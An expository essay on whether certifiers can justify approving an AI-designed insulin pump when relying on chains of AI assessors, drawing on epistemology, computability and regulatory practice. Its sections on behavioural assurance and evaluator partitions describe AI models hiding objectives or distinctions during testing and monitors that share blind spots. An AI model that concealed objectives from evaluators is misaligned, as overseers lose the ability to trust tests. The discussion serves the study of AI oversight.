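# Certifying AI-designed systems with AI assessors: whether the chain of trust can justify approval

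## What certification is and how AI assessors create a regress

Certification is a procedure in which an outside body, the certifier, examines a product, system or organisation and attests that it meets stated requirements. The certifier may be a government agency or a private company that a government has authorised. Hospitals, airlines and ordinary buyers rely on the certifier because they cannot carry out the examination themselves.

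By 2026, manufacturers were using AI to design products and write the documents that describe them, and certifiers were using it to help read those documents. An AI designer is an AI system that produces the design, code or model submitted for approval. An AI assessor is an AI system whose findings a certifier relies on when judging a submission. The certifier needs a reason to trust the AI assessor. If that reason is another AI assessor's finding, the certifier needs a reason to trust that assessor too. This is the regress of trust, and people who work on certification and AI safety disagree about whether an approval can be justified despite it.

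### An insulin pump from design to patient

The example here is an imaginary insulin pump that runs without its wearer's help. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software works out a dose, and the pump delivers it. A fault in the dosing code can kill the wearer. The manufacturer's engineers gave an AI designer a specification, which is a written statement of what the pump must do (such as never exceed a set dose per hour and stop if the sensor fails). The AI then produced the hardware design and all of the software. The pump would take the same route to market as a real one in the European Union.

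The manufacturer sends a technical file to a notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law. The file contains the specification, an analysis of what could go wrong, test reports, clinical evidence and an account of how the software was developed. The notified body's engineers and clinicians review it and send questions. If the answers satisfy them, the notified body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer may put the CE mark on the pump and sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer would apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency whose own staff do the review.

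The certificate states that the notified body examined the evidence for this device and this intended use, and found that the legal requirements were met. It doesn't guarantee that the code has no faults, but the doctor who prescribes the pump, the insurer who pays for it and the patient who wears it all rely on the certificate. Hardly any of them will see the evidence.

A certifier can test the product, review documents and audit the organisation. Testing the product means running the pump, for instance by feeding it simulated glucose readings and measuring the doses. This shows how the pump behaves under the conditions someone thought to try. Document review means reading the manufacturer's account of the design and its evidence, including tests the manufacturer ran itself. An audit examines how the organisation controls design changes, trains its staff and handles complaints.

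Most European medical device certificates concern the manufacturer's organisation. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that 57% of certificates under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) fall under the chapters on the manufacturer's quality management system and its surveillance, and 34% under the chapter on a device's technical documentation. So much of the confidence in a certified device is confidence in the people and procedures behind it. For the AI-designed pump, the audited procedures govern the engineers who supervised the design, and those engineers may have read little of the code.

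### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Any assessor, human or AI, can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of real faults it fails to report, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it reports as faulty.

Suppose the pump's software has 200 modules, of which 10 contain a serious fault. An AI assessor flags 8 of the 10 faulty modules and 19 of the 190 sound ones. Its miss rate is 2/10, or 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 19/190, or 10%. The certifier receives 27 reports, of which 8 are correct. Of the 173 modules that the assessor passed, 2 are faulty, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all 200 modules, so the assessment gave the certifier some useful information.

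If the assessor's miss rate rises to 60% and its false-alarm rate stays the same, it flags 4 faulty modules and 19 sound ones. Among the 177 modules it passes, 6 have serious faults, or about 3.4%. The patient's risk from undetected faults has tripled, but the certifier sees only slightly fewer reports, 23 instead of 27.

A certifier can identify false alarms by following up on what the assessor flags. Misses don't appear in the assessor's output, so to count them the certifier must know from some other source where the faults are. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an assessor that flags every module has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

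### Why certifiers turn to AI

The main argument for AI assessors is that people read too slowly to check software written by an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump's software has 200,000 lines and a careful engineer reads 200 lines an hour. One reading takes 1,000 hours, more than half a working year, and the AI designer could replace the whole program before the engineer had read more than a small part of it. Certifiers do not read human-written software line by line either. They have relied on the developers having understood what they wrote, which is a weaker assumption when the developer is an AI.

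The published figures on reviewers are less clear evidence of a shortage than is usually suggested. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 32,898 applications under the MDR up to the end of February 2026, and 18,010 certificates. The difference between these totals doesn't measure the backlog, because the applications include refused and withdrawn ones as well as 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. The study does show long waits. Where a certificate covers both the quality system and a product, 51% of notified bodies with such certificates reported taking 13 to 18 months from signed contract to issue, and another 31% reported taking 19 to 24 months.

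But lack of staff does not seem to be the main cause. Notified bodies cited insufficient resources 30 times as a reason for refusing applications, compared with 131 times for incomplete applications and 156 times for devices outside their remit. Team-NB (2026), the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, reported that its members cut internal assessment staff by 8% and subcontractors by 21% in 2025, and that they now have "too many resources". Team-NB is a trade association with a stake in the pending revision of the rules, so its account deserves some caution. It attributes the spare capacity to manufacturers holding back applications until that revision passes. If the applications return all at once, that capacity could run out quickly, and training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months.

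Spare staff under one law also do not help much under another that requires its own designations, as the EU's AI Act does. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a Team-NB warning that too few organisations would be available to review AI devices under the Act.

In the United States, the problem looks more like a simple staff shortage. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the US government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. More than a year later, the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), though that article concerns drugs and biologics more than devices.

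None of these counts measures how much of the submitted material an AI produced. Team-NB's members received 86 MDR applications for AI and machine-learning devices in 2025, about half the previous year's number, but that category describes what a device contains. A pump with conventional software would fall outside it even if an AI had written every line. So the figures do not show that AI-designed devices are overwhelming reviewers today. The stronger reason to expect trouble is that an AI designer can write faster than a person can read, and hiring more reviewers does little to close that gap.

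### What certifiers already do with AI

Notified bodies have started by using AI for routine work. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, covered a May 2026 conference of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) in Lisbon, where the lawyer Erik Vollebregt listed the uses he knew of: checking that files are complete and use terms consistently, managing checklists, drafting documents and handling several languages. The notified body TÜV SÜD trained its internal system, IDAS, on data from manufacturers who volunteered. IDAS compares blocks of text, picks out references to standards and marks changes between versions. Another, GMED, built its online application portal first and is working out where to use AI in it. At a RAPS conference in Barcelona that November, a panel again described use by both notified bodies and manufacturers, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*.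 Speakers in a separate session there advised users to validate such tools and then go beyond validation in looking for problems, according to RAPS's *AI in regulatory*.

The speakers in Lisbon agreed that people must make the decisions. Vollebregt pointed out that the law on notified bodies is still "based on qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". An audience member asked who would be liable if a manufacturer's AI put an error into the file, the notified body missed it and a patient was harmed. Vollebregt answered that the human who decided what went into the submission is responsible. Assigning liability this way doesn't make the error more likely to be caught.

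The FDA went further in June 2025, when it launched Elsa, an internal assistant built on a large language model, to summarise reports of harm, compare labels and help review trial protocols. Officials maintained that month that Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent things, when staff used it on document libraries, according to RAPS's *FDA*, a news report from an industry meeting. Within weeks, three employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of them: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem. These are anecdotes from a few staff about an early version and give no error rate.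 The FDA has since changed the underlying model.

Elsa 4.0 came out in May 2026 with HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 of the FDA's data systems. Staff used to bring documents to Elsa, but the FDA is now connecting it directly to the submission data. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency also announced plans in December 2025 for AI agents to support premarket reviews, although several of the officials behind the programme have since left. At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but would not rule out its doing so in the future (Hogan Lovells, *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*).

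Much of a judgment happens before the decision, so the statement "AI makes no decisions" is less informative than it sounds. It is more useful to ask whether an AI error could change the verdict on a product without anybody noticing. By that standard, some uses are plainly administrative. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA receives about 12,000 public-records requests a year and handles them 85% more efficiently with AI. An error in handling those requests does not put a faulty pump on the market. Using AI to check that a submission is complete is nearly as harmless, since a reviewer who needs a missing test report will usually notice its absence.

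Retrieval and summary are different because they affect what evidence the reviewer sees. Athni describes a reviewer of a new implant who uses HALO to search earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, trial results and reports of harm all at once. If the search leaves out a cluster of injuries with a similar device, the reviewer still makes the decision, but on evidence that an AI selected. The FDA also uses AI to help pick out low-risk facilities for a pilot scheme of one-day inspections. If a risky factory is picked by mistake, it gets a lighter inspection. Drafting questions partly belongs in this category too, because what an auditor finds depends a good deal on what the auditor asks. Vollebregt said he can tell when auditors have started using AI because their questions become more polished and more numerous.

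The FDA says its experts verify every input, analysis and output. Full verification would deal with the problem, but it would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. People also tend to accept automated results without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. Meanwhile, TÜV SÜD is considering letting its AI communicate with a manufacturer's AI, and Vollebregt imagines the two systems signing off simple matters and passing only the hard ones to people.

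### The regress in steps

In the insulin pump example, a problem arises if the notified body relies on an AI assessor to evaluate the software.

1. The notified body may certify the pump only if it has good reason to believe that the software meets the requirements.
2. Its staff cannot read enough of the software to form that belief themselves, so they rely on the findings of an AI assessor, A1.
3. A1's findings are a good reason only if A1's miss rate is low enough, and the notified body needs good reason to believe that it is.
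4. Establishing A1's miss rate takes something that can find the faults A1 misses. If people cannot do this at the necessary scale, the job falls to another AI assessor, A2.
5. A2's findings about A1 are a good reason only if A2's own miss rate is low enough, so step 3 applies to A2, and then to A3.
6. If every assessor needs another in this way, the notified body never reaches the good reason that step 1 demands.

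Steps 2 and 4 are claims about what people can do, so evidence could overturn them. Step 3 is a claim about what counts as a reason, so rejecting it requires a different kind of argument. Alan Shark, a public-policy scholar at George Mason University, raises the same difficulty more briefly by asking who audits the auditor. In *AI auditing AI*, he replies that humans must stay involved at some point, then adds that a third level of AI might check the second, which would lengthen the chain.

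Philosophers have known this pattern since antiquity. It is called Agrippa's trilemma, after a Greek sceptic. If someone asks for the reason behind a belief, and then for the reason behind that reason, the chain can continue in only three ways.

The regress can go on forever, but no notified body could assemble the endless line of assessors the pump would then need. Even a long finite line leaves the last assessor unchecked.

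The chain of trust can run in a circle, where A1 validates A2 and A2 validates A1. This can happen by accident, for example when one developer validates its assessor by checking that it agrees with a second system, and the second system's developer validated that one by checking that it agrees with the first. Two assessors with the same blind spot would pass each other.

The chain can also stop. The sceptics held that any stopping point is a bare assumption, which an opponent can reject as freely as the proponent asserts it. A certifier that wants to stop therefore needs an anchor, something it can trust without another assessor of the same kind, and it must explain why the anchor deserves that trust.

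The positions differ mainly on whether such an anchor exists and what it is. Sceptics hold that a chain of AI assessors cannot justify an approval, however long it is. Others think no further assessor is needed, because a well-measured miss rate is reason enough to rely on an AI assessor. Defenders of the existing institutions would end the chain with accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognises that a certifier is competent and impartial, under rules that can extend to the certifier's use of AI. Advocates of formal methods would end it with a proof checker, a small program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Some, like the speakers in Lisbon, would end it with the judgment of a qualified person who is accountable for the decision.

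## The case that a chain of AI assessors cannot justify approval

Sceptics argue that adding a second AI assessor to check the first, or a third to check the second, gives a notified body no good reason to certify the insulin pump. They have four main arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Circular evidence

Suppose the AI designer states that module 14 of the pump's software never exceeds the permitted dose. The notified body passes the statement to its AI assessor, A1. A1 replies that the statement is correct, and the notified body files the reply as evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term semantic laundering for cases like this, where a system accepts a weakly supported claim as an observation because it arrived through a trusted interface. The evidence on file is one language model's endorsement of another's claim,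 and nobody has run the pump or measured a dose.

Romanchuk and Bondar sort software tools into three classes. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims. They then assume a system that treats its main model's claims and its tools' outputs as interchangeable, accepts every tool's output as an observation, and lets those outputs affect which claims count as established. Such a system uses generated claims to justify other generated claims, and they conclude that circular justification is unavoidable. In their view, a more capable assessor wouldn't help, because it would still produce claims and not observations. An auditor looking for an observation to support the approval of module 14 would trace the record back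 to A1 and find none.

The proof establishes less than this conclusion suggests. It shows that one generated claim can affect the standing of another, not that a claim can support itself. A human engineer's opinion of module 14 is also a claim, yet certifiers reasonably rely on engineers with good records. A thermometer reading is useful because it depends on the temperature, and an assessor's report can likewise depend on whether a module is faulty. In the example of the 200 modules, a module that A1 had passed was much less likely to be faulty than one picked at random, so A1's report carried information, whatever class of tool A1 belongs to. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit their theorem to systems that do not label outputs by class, and they propose labelling as the remedy. A notified body that files A1's reply as a hypothesis can still use it to decide which modules to test on a bench.

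But this reply assumes that the notified body knows A1's miss rate, and there is a deeper circularity in how it might find out. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. But somebody has to look to check whether there really was a goldfinch outside the window. A camera doesn't remove the problem, because someone must look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument that reads it. Anyone who accepts the premises of this argument is therefore already relying on perception, which Alston called epistemic circularity. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion that perception is reliable is not one of its premises.

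Jonathan Vogel devised a case closer to certification, which Titelbaum sets out in full in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each day she reads the gauge, believes that the tank holds what the gauge shows, and notes that the two match. After many days she concludes that the gauge is always right, although she has never checked the tank any other way. Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, every step of Roxanne's reasoning is justified under reliabilism, which seems absurd. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable.

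A notified body could repeat Roxanne's mistake without noticing. Suppose it measures A1 against a list of faults drawn up by A2, a lightly modified copy of A1. A1 flagged 27 of the 200 modules, and A2 flags the same 27. Measured against A2's list, A1's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, although its real rates are 20% and 10%.

Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's check is a "no-lose investigation". She knows beforehand that it could lead her to think the gauge reliable but could never give her evidence that it is not. A check can support a conclusion only if it could also have counted against it. Comparing A1 with A2 is slightly better, because the two might have disagreed, but the comparison could not have revealed faults that both assessors miss.

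Roxanne can easily check her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Alston's argument concerned what he called basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, where every otherwise good argument for a source's reliability draws on that same source. An AI assessor is not a basic source, because engineers can compare its findings with the doses a real pump delivers, or with faults whose location they already know. Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said very little about what makes such a check "independent", and this is the hard part for AI assessors. Two assessors from different companies may still fail on the same modules, and only measurement can show how often they do.

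The sceptic could insist that the notified body must establish the reliability of every source, including the engineer's eyes, before using it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this demand leads to circular reasoning, like that in Agrippa's trilemma, because nobody has infinitely many sources to check with. By that standard nobody knows anything, and most philosophers would rather accept some circularity.

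Alston accepted that a circular argument can justify belief in a source that is in fact reliable, but he thought this offered "a stone instead of bread", since the same would be true of crystal-ball gazing if it were reliable. A paper in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as "surprisingly divided". A notified body has to tell good assessors from bad ones and defend its choice to people who doubt it, and a circular argument helps with neither.

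### Distinctions that an assessor does not draw

If two modules look identical to an assessor, it cannot pass one and fail the other. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of evaluation on this observation. An evaluator A turns each possible input s into a percept P_A(s), which is whatever A registers about s. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same cell when P_A(s) = P_A(s′), and the cells form A's partition of the inputs. Because A computes its verdict from the percept alone, it must give the same verdict to every input in a cell.

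Mahran illustrates this with twenty inputs, but four are enough. Suppose versions of a pump module can differ in whether they calculate ordinary doses correctly and whether they stop the pump when the glucose sensor fails. Assessor A1 checks only the ordinary doses. Assessor A2, this time a different system rather than a copy, checks only what happens when the sensor fails.

| Version | Ordinary doses | When the sensor fails | What A1 registers | What A2 registers |
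|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | stops | correct | stops |
| 2 | correct | keeps dosing | correct | keeps dosing |
| 3 | wrong | stops | wrong | stops |
| 4 | wrong | keeps dosing | wrong | keeps dosing |

A1 can't tell version 1 from version 2, or version 3 from version 4. If A1 passes version 1, it also passes version 2, which keeps delivering insulin without any information about the wearer's glucose level. Harder dose calculations don't help A1 tell versions 1 and 2 apart, because both get them all right.

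The same limit applies when A1 examines another assessor. Any marking scheme that A1 can apply must accept the same answers for versions 1 and 2, so an assessor that checks both properties and one that checks only doses can get the same perfect score. The score shows that the candidate draws at least the distinctions A1 draws, but not whether it draws any others. A model that draws finer distinctions can also hide them by behaving exactly like a coarser one. To find out whether A1's partition is fine enough for the pump, the notified body needs an evaluator with a finer partition, and it must then find out whether that evaluator's partition is fine enough.

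Mahran calls this regress ungrounded even when it is finite, because no assessor lower in the chain can confirm that the verdicts of the most discriminating assessor are right. When the number of inputs is finite, so is the number of possible refinements. Starting from A1, at most two refinements lead to the finest possible partition, in which each of the four versions has its own cell. Suppose an assessor A3 has that partition. A1 can detect that A3 gives different verdicts on two versions that look the same to A1, but it cannot determine whether A3 passed the safe version and failed the dangerous one, or the reverse.

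The theory offers a good answer, which is to combine assessors that group the versions differently. A2 separates versions 1 and 2, which A1 groups together, and A1 separates versions 1 and 3, which A2 groups together. Together, these two coarse assessors distinguish all four versions. Mahran proves that adding an evaluator increases what a group can distinguish if and only if it separates a pair that none of the others separate, so a second copy of A1 would add nothing. The added evaluator need not be an AI. An engineer can tell version 1 from version 2 by unplugging the sensor and watching whether the pump stops.

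The theory matters less for assessors that read code than the example suggests. Mahran counts anything a system can repeat back as a distinction it draws, so a language model that can copy its input draws every possible distinction between inputs, and its mistakes are failures of competence. An assessor that reads the source code of versions 1 and 2 receives different text for each, so if it passes both, it has judged the text badly. The limit applies fully only to assessors that receive test results or a summary.

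Mahran's regress applies to people as much as to machines. No human reviewer has ever been able to prove that their distinctions were fine enough. If an ungrounded regress alone made an approval unjustified, every certificate human reviewers have issued would be unjustified too.

### Undecidability

A mathematical version of the sceptical case starts from Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

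The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. For any program M and input w, we can write pump software that first runs M on w and, once M has finished, calculates doses correctly. This software works if M finishes, and otherwise never delivers a dose. An algorithm that could always tell whether pump software works could therefore also tell whether any given program finishes, so no such algorithm can exist.

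Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the result to towers of AI supervisors in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper argues that a supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises to judge everything that AI might do. If the supervisor also modifies itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still supervise correctly after its next modification. Another supervisor placed above it has the same problem. No matter how many are added, the top one has no supervisor, so every certificate the tower issues depends on an uncertified system.

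Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Suppose the last instruction before the pump's motor moves reduces any dose above the limit to the limit. A short proof then shows that no single dose command exceeds the limit, however complicated the rest of the code is. Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions, and "will this supervisor still work after this update?" is one question. It may be very hard to answer, but the theorem doesn't make it unanswerable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle answer such a question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. The paper also discusses requiring the AI to supply a formal proof that a simpler program can check.

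A certifier also doesn't need a method that gets every case right. It can refuse any pump that the manufacturer hasn't shown to be safe, although this means rejecting some safe pumps. Certifiers already put the burden of proof on the applicant in this way.

The tower argument is also weak because it assumes that the supervisors modify themselves. A notified body can freeze the version of A1 that it uses and reassess A1 after each update, as manufacturers must do with significant changes to a device. Freezing A1 removes the uncertainty that the theorem describes, though it doesn't show that A1 is any good.

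The same paper contains a more elementary result that is harder to avoid. For any finite set of tests, somebody could write a program that passes all of them and fails on some other input. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that such programs are likely to arise by accident. The result shows only that passing tests never logically guarantees good behaviour on other inputs, so the value of the tests depends on what else the certifier knows about the program.

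### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar argument about the regulation of AI models in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural assurance means judging a model by its outputs, through standard tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that outputs cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

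They call the result an audit gap, meaning that a rule presupposes evidence that would require deeper access to the model than independent evaluators have. Each of the seven laws and guidelines they examine most closely has this gap in at least one of its claims. They checked only four of the 21 entries in their wider inventory against the primary legal text, and they acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment. The distinction behind the ratings is more persuasive than the ratings. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias or robustness, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

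To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu would add three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and predicts from them whether some property is present.
- Activation patching alters parts of those activations to find out which components a behaviour depends on.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal feature appeared during safety training.

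Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent verifier reproduces all three kinds of evidence in a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails. The probe would have to rank a case with the property being tested for above a case without it at least 95% of the time. In one study they cite, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They think probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models.

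Defenders of behavioural testing reply that aviation and medical-device regulators have long approved products on this sort of evidence. Seth and Sankarapu agree that it works for bounded claims, and add that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a device can fail. Engineers can test, and sometimes prove, that the insulin pump never exceeds its hourly limit, because that claim is about outputs. Claims about the AI assessor can be bounded too. A test can support the claim that A1 misses fewer than 5% of sensor-handling faults in code of this type, but not the claim that A1 has no blind spots. The argument is therefore strong against a notified body that needs A1 to have no blind spots, and much weaker against one that needs only the bounded claim.

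Internal evidence also has limits. Mahran shows that when a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, this does not prove that the model fails to distinguish them. Finding nothing proves absence only if the probe loses none of the information it reads. A probe is in effect another assessor whose miss rate somebody has to measure. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it may replace one fragile kind of assurance with another. They hope that agreement between three different methods will be harder to produce by accident than a good result from one. They say that if the pilot fails, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate.

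### Certainty and fallible reasons

The four arguments show that assessors of one kind cannot provide certainty. If A1, A2 and A3 all miss the same faults, their agreement is no evidence that those faults are absent, and adding a fourth assessor with the same weakness would not change that. However, the notified body needs only a good reason to believe that A1's miss rate is low enough, and a good reason can turn out to be wrong. Bench measurements and faults in known places can provide such reasons without another AI assessor, and some philosophers argue that even an endless chain of probable reasons can justify a belief.

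## The case that measured reliability is enough

Another view is that the notified body can stop at its first assessor, A1. If A1 catches nearly all serious faults in pump software, and the notified body has good evidence of this, it has good reason to rely on A1 and doesn't need A2. The regress then stops at step 4, where the job of checking A1 passed to another AI.

### Reliable processes and reasons to think them reliable

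The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this view its basic form in 1979 with process reliabilism, the theory that Vogel attacked with the fuel-gauge case. Goldman called a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, and he later compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's cup will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The drinker doesn't have to understand the machine, or even have a reason to think it reliable, so the regress never starts.

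This is too permissive for a certifier. It would count an approval as justified even if the notified body had chosen A1 by tossing a coin and happened to get a good assessor. A certifier also has to show other people that its assessor is reliable.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, add this requirement in a version of the theory for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A simulation runs through far more steps than a person could follow, so nobody can justify its result by checking each one. They argue that scientists may believe the result anyway if the simulation is reliable, but that they need reasons for thinking so, which can come from four sources:

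- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which compares models built in different ways. If they agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
- The record of successes and failures that a technique has built up.
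- Expert knowledge of which assumptions are sound and which results are plausible.

One of their examples is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one modelling individual people and the other modelling populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5–10% more of the population infected. The researchers traced the difference to the second simulation's cruder treatment of contacts between people.

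Not all of these sources are available for A1. Verification needs a mathematical model to check the program against, and nobody has written one for finding faults in pump software. Validation works better, because engineers can compare A1's reports with faults they already know about. Robustness analysis works only if the assessors differ enough. A1's track record is short, and much of it loses its value whenever the developer replaces the model, as happened with the FDA's Elsa. Expert knowledge is available, but Durán and Formanek consider it rather weak by itself.

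Durán and Formanek discuss an objection from Julian Newman, who argues that people can understand well-engineered software part by part, so opacity is a sign of bad practice. They reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose. Newman's remedy of building software in parts people can understand would be even harder to apply to a language model, because its developers trained it rather than writing it module by module.

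But asking for reasons brings back the regress. Durán and Formanek point out that a simulation can go wrong because a supposedly random number generator isn't random, so the processes that support a simulation must be reliable too. This produces a chain of reliable processes, and they leave open where it ends, writing, "Unfortunately, we cannot answer this question here."

### An endless chain of probabilities

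*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) argues that such a chain doesn't have to end. The argument uses only elementary probability, and an early version appeared in *Infinitism Regained* (2007).

Suppose A2 has approved A1, A3 has approved A2, and so on upwards. The first claim in the chain is that A1 is fit for its job, meaning that its miss rate on pump software is below the notified body's limit. The second is that A2 is fit to judge assessors like A1, the third is that A3 is fit to judge assessors like A2, and so on. Two numbers connect each claim to the next one up:

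- a is the probability that a claim is true if the next claim up is true. For the first claim, it is the chance that A1 is fit, given that A2 is a competent judge.
- b is the probability that a claim is true if the next claim up is false. A1 may be fit even though A2 is a poor judge, simply because A1's developers did good work.

Let p be the probability of a claim and p′ the probability of the next one up. The next claim is either true or false, so

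p = ap′ + b(1 − p′) = b + (a − b)p′.

The same equation holds for p′, so we can substitute it, and keep going. With n levels above A1, this gives

p = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + b(a − b)ⁿ⁻¹ + (a − b)ⁿpₙ,

where pₙ is the probability that the top assessor is fit. If a − b is between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the other terms add up to b/(1 − a + b).

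If a = 0.99 and b = 0.2, an endless chain gives a probability of 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, that A1 is fit. Each level multiplies the top assessor's influence by 0.79, so after ten levels the influence is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%.

| Levels above A1 | Chance A1 is fit if the top assessor is fit | Chance A1 is fit if the top assessor is unfit | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 20.0% | 79.0 |
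| 2 | 98.2% | 35.8% | 62.4 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 65.9% | 30.8 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 86.2% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 95.3% | 94.4% | 0.9 |

With twenty levels it hardly matters whether the top assessor is any good. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

Trust need not fall towards zero as a chain gets longer, because a claim can be true even though its support has failed. Multiplying a hundred links at 99% each gives only 37%, but this leaves out b, the chance of such a claim being true. The philosopher C. I. Lewis left out b in 1929 when he argued that an endless chain of probabilities would bring the final probability down to zero, and Bertrand Russell did the same in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the mistake to Russell in a letter, and Russell conceded it. Lewis did not, and he doubted that anyone could produce an endless chain with a result above zero, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg's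 formula produces many such chains.

The result is less helpful to a certifier than it seems. If the top assessor is fit, adding levels lowers the probability that A1 is fit from 99% to 95%, and longer chains only bring that probability closer to the value that a and b determine. A notified body that has one assessor it can trust should therefore have that assessor check A1 directly. A 5% chance that A1 is unfit may also be too high for an insulin pump. Atkinson and Peijnenburg themselves say that probabilistic support is necessary for justification but not sufficient.

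One more link leads from A1 to the pump, and it shows how much b can contribute. In the example of the 200 modules, 98.8% of those that A1 passed were sound, but if an assessor had passed modules at random, 95% of those it passed would have been sound. So b for this link is 0.95, and it reflects the quality of the AI designer's work, not that of any assessor.

### Evidence for a and b

Since the top of a long chain contributes almost nothing, the probability at the bottom depends almost entirely on a and b. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with bacteria. A daughter cell has a certain trait with a probability of 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if its mother did not. With an endless line of ancestors, any one bacterium has a two-thirds chance of having the trait. Biologists can estimate the two numbers by counting cells in many batches. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that such observations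 distinguish a real chain from a fairy tale with the same structure.

To estimate a and b in the same way, a notified body would need many AI assessors, some approved by competent judges and others by incompetent ones, and would have to count how many in each group were actually fit. To do that, it would need a way to recognise a fit assessor without relying on the chain. If it had one, it could apply it directly to A1 and would not need the chain.

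Rough estimates aren't good enough either. If the notified body knows only that a is between 0.95 and 0.99 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the limit could be anywhere from 67% to 97%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that people can question a and b in turn. Each would then become the end of a further chain, and the chains would form a network in which distant claims also lose their influence. This network is coherent, but every new chain needs its own measurements.

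Philosophers have also disputed whether the endless chain justifies anything. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that someone who knows a and b can calculate the answer in a few lines, so the justification comes from those two numbers and the deduction. Someone reasoning along the chain would rely at every step on a claim that still needed support. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* likewise concludes that Peijnenburg and Atkinson fail to address the traditional problem. Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it is compatible with foundationalism, the view that justification starts from beliefs that need no support from other beliefs.

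Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that a and b are unlike traditional foundations, because they describe only what to expect if something else is true. They don't want to argue about whether to call this foundationalism. A certifier hardly needs to settle that question, since both sides agree that the justification comes from the evidence for a and b.

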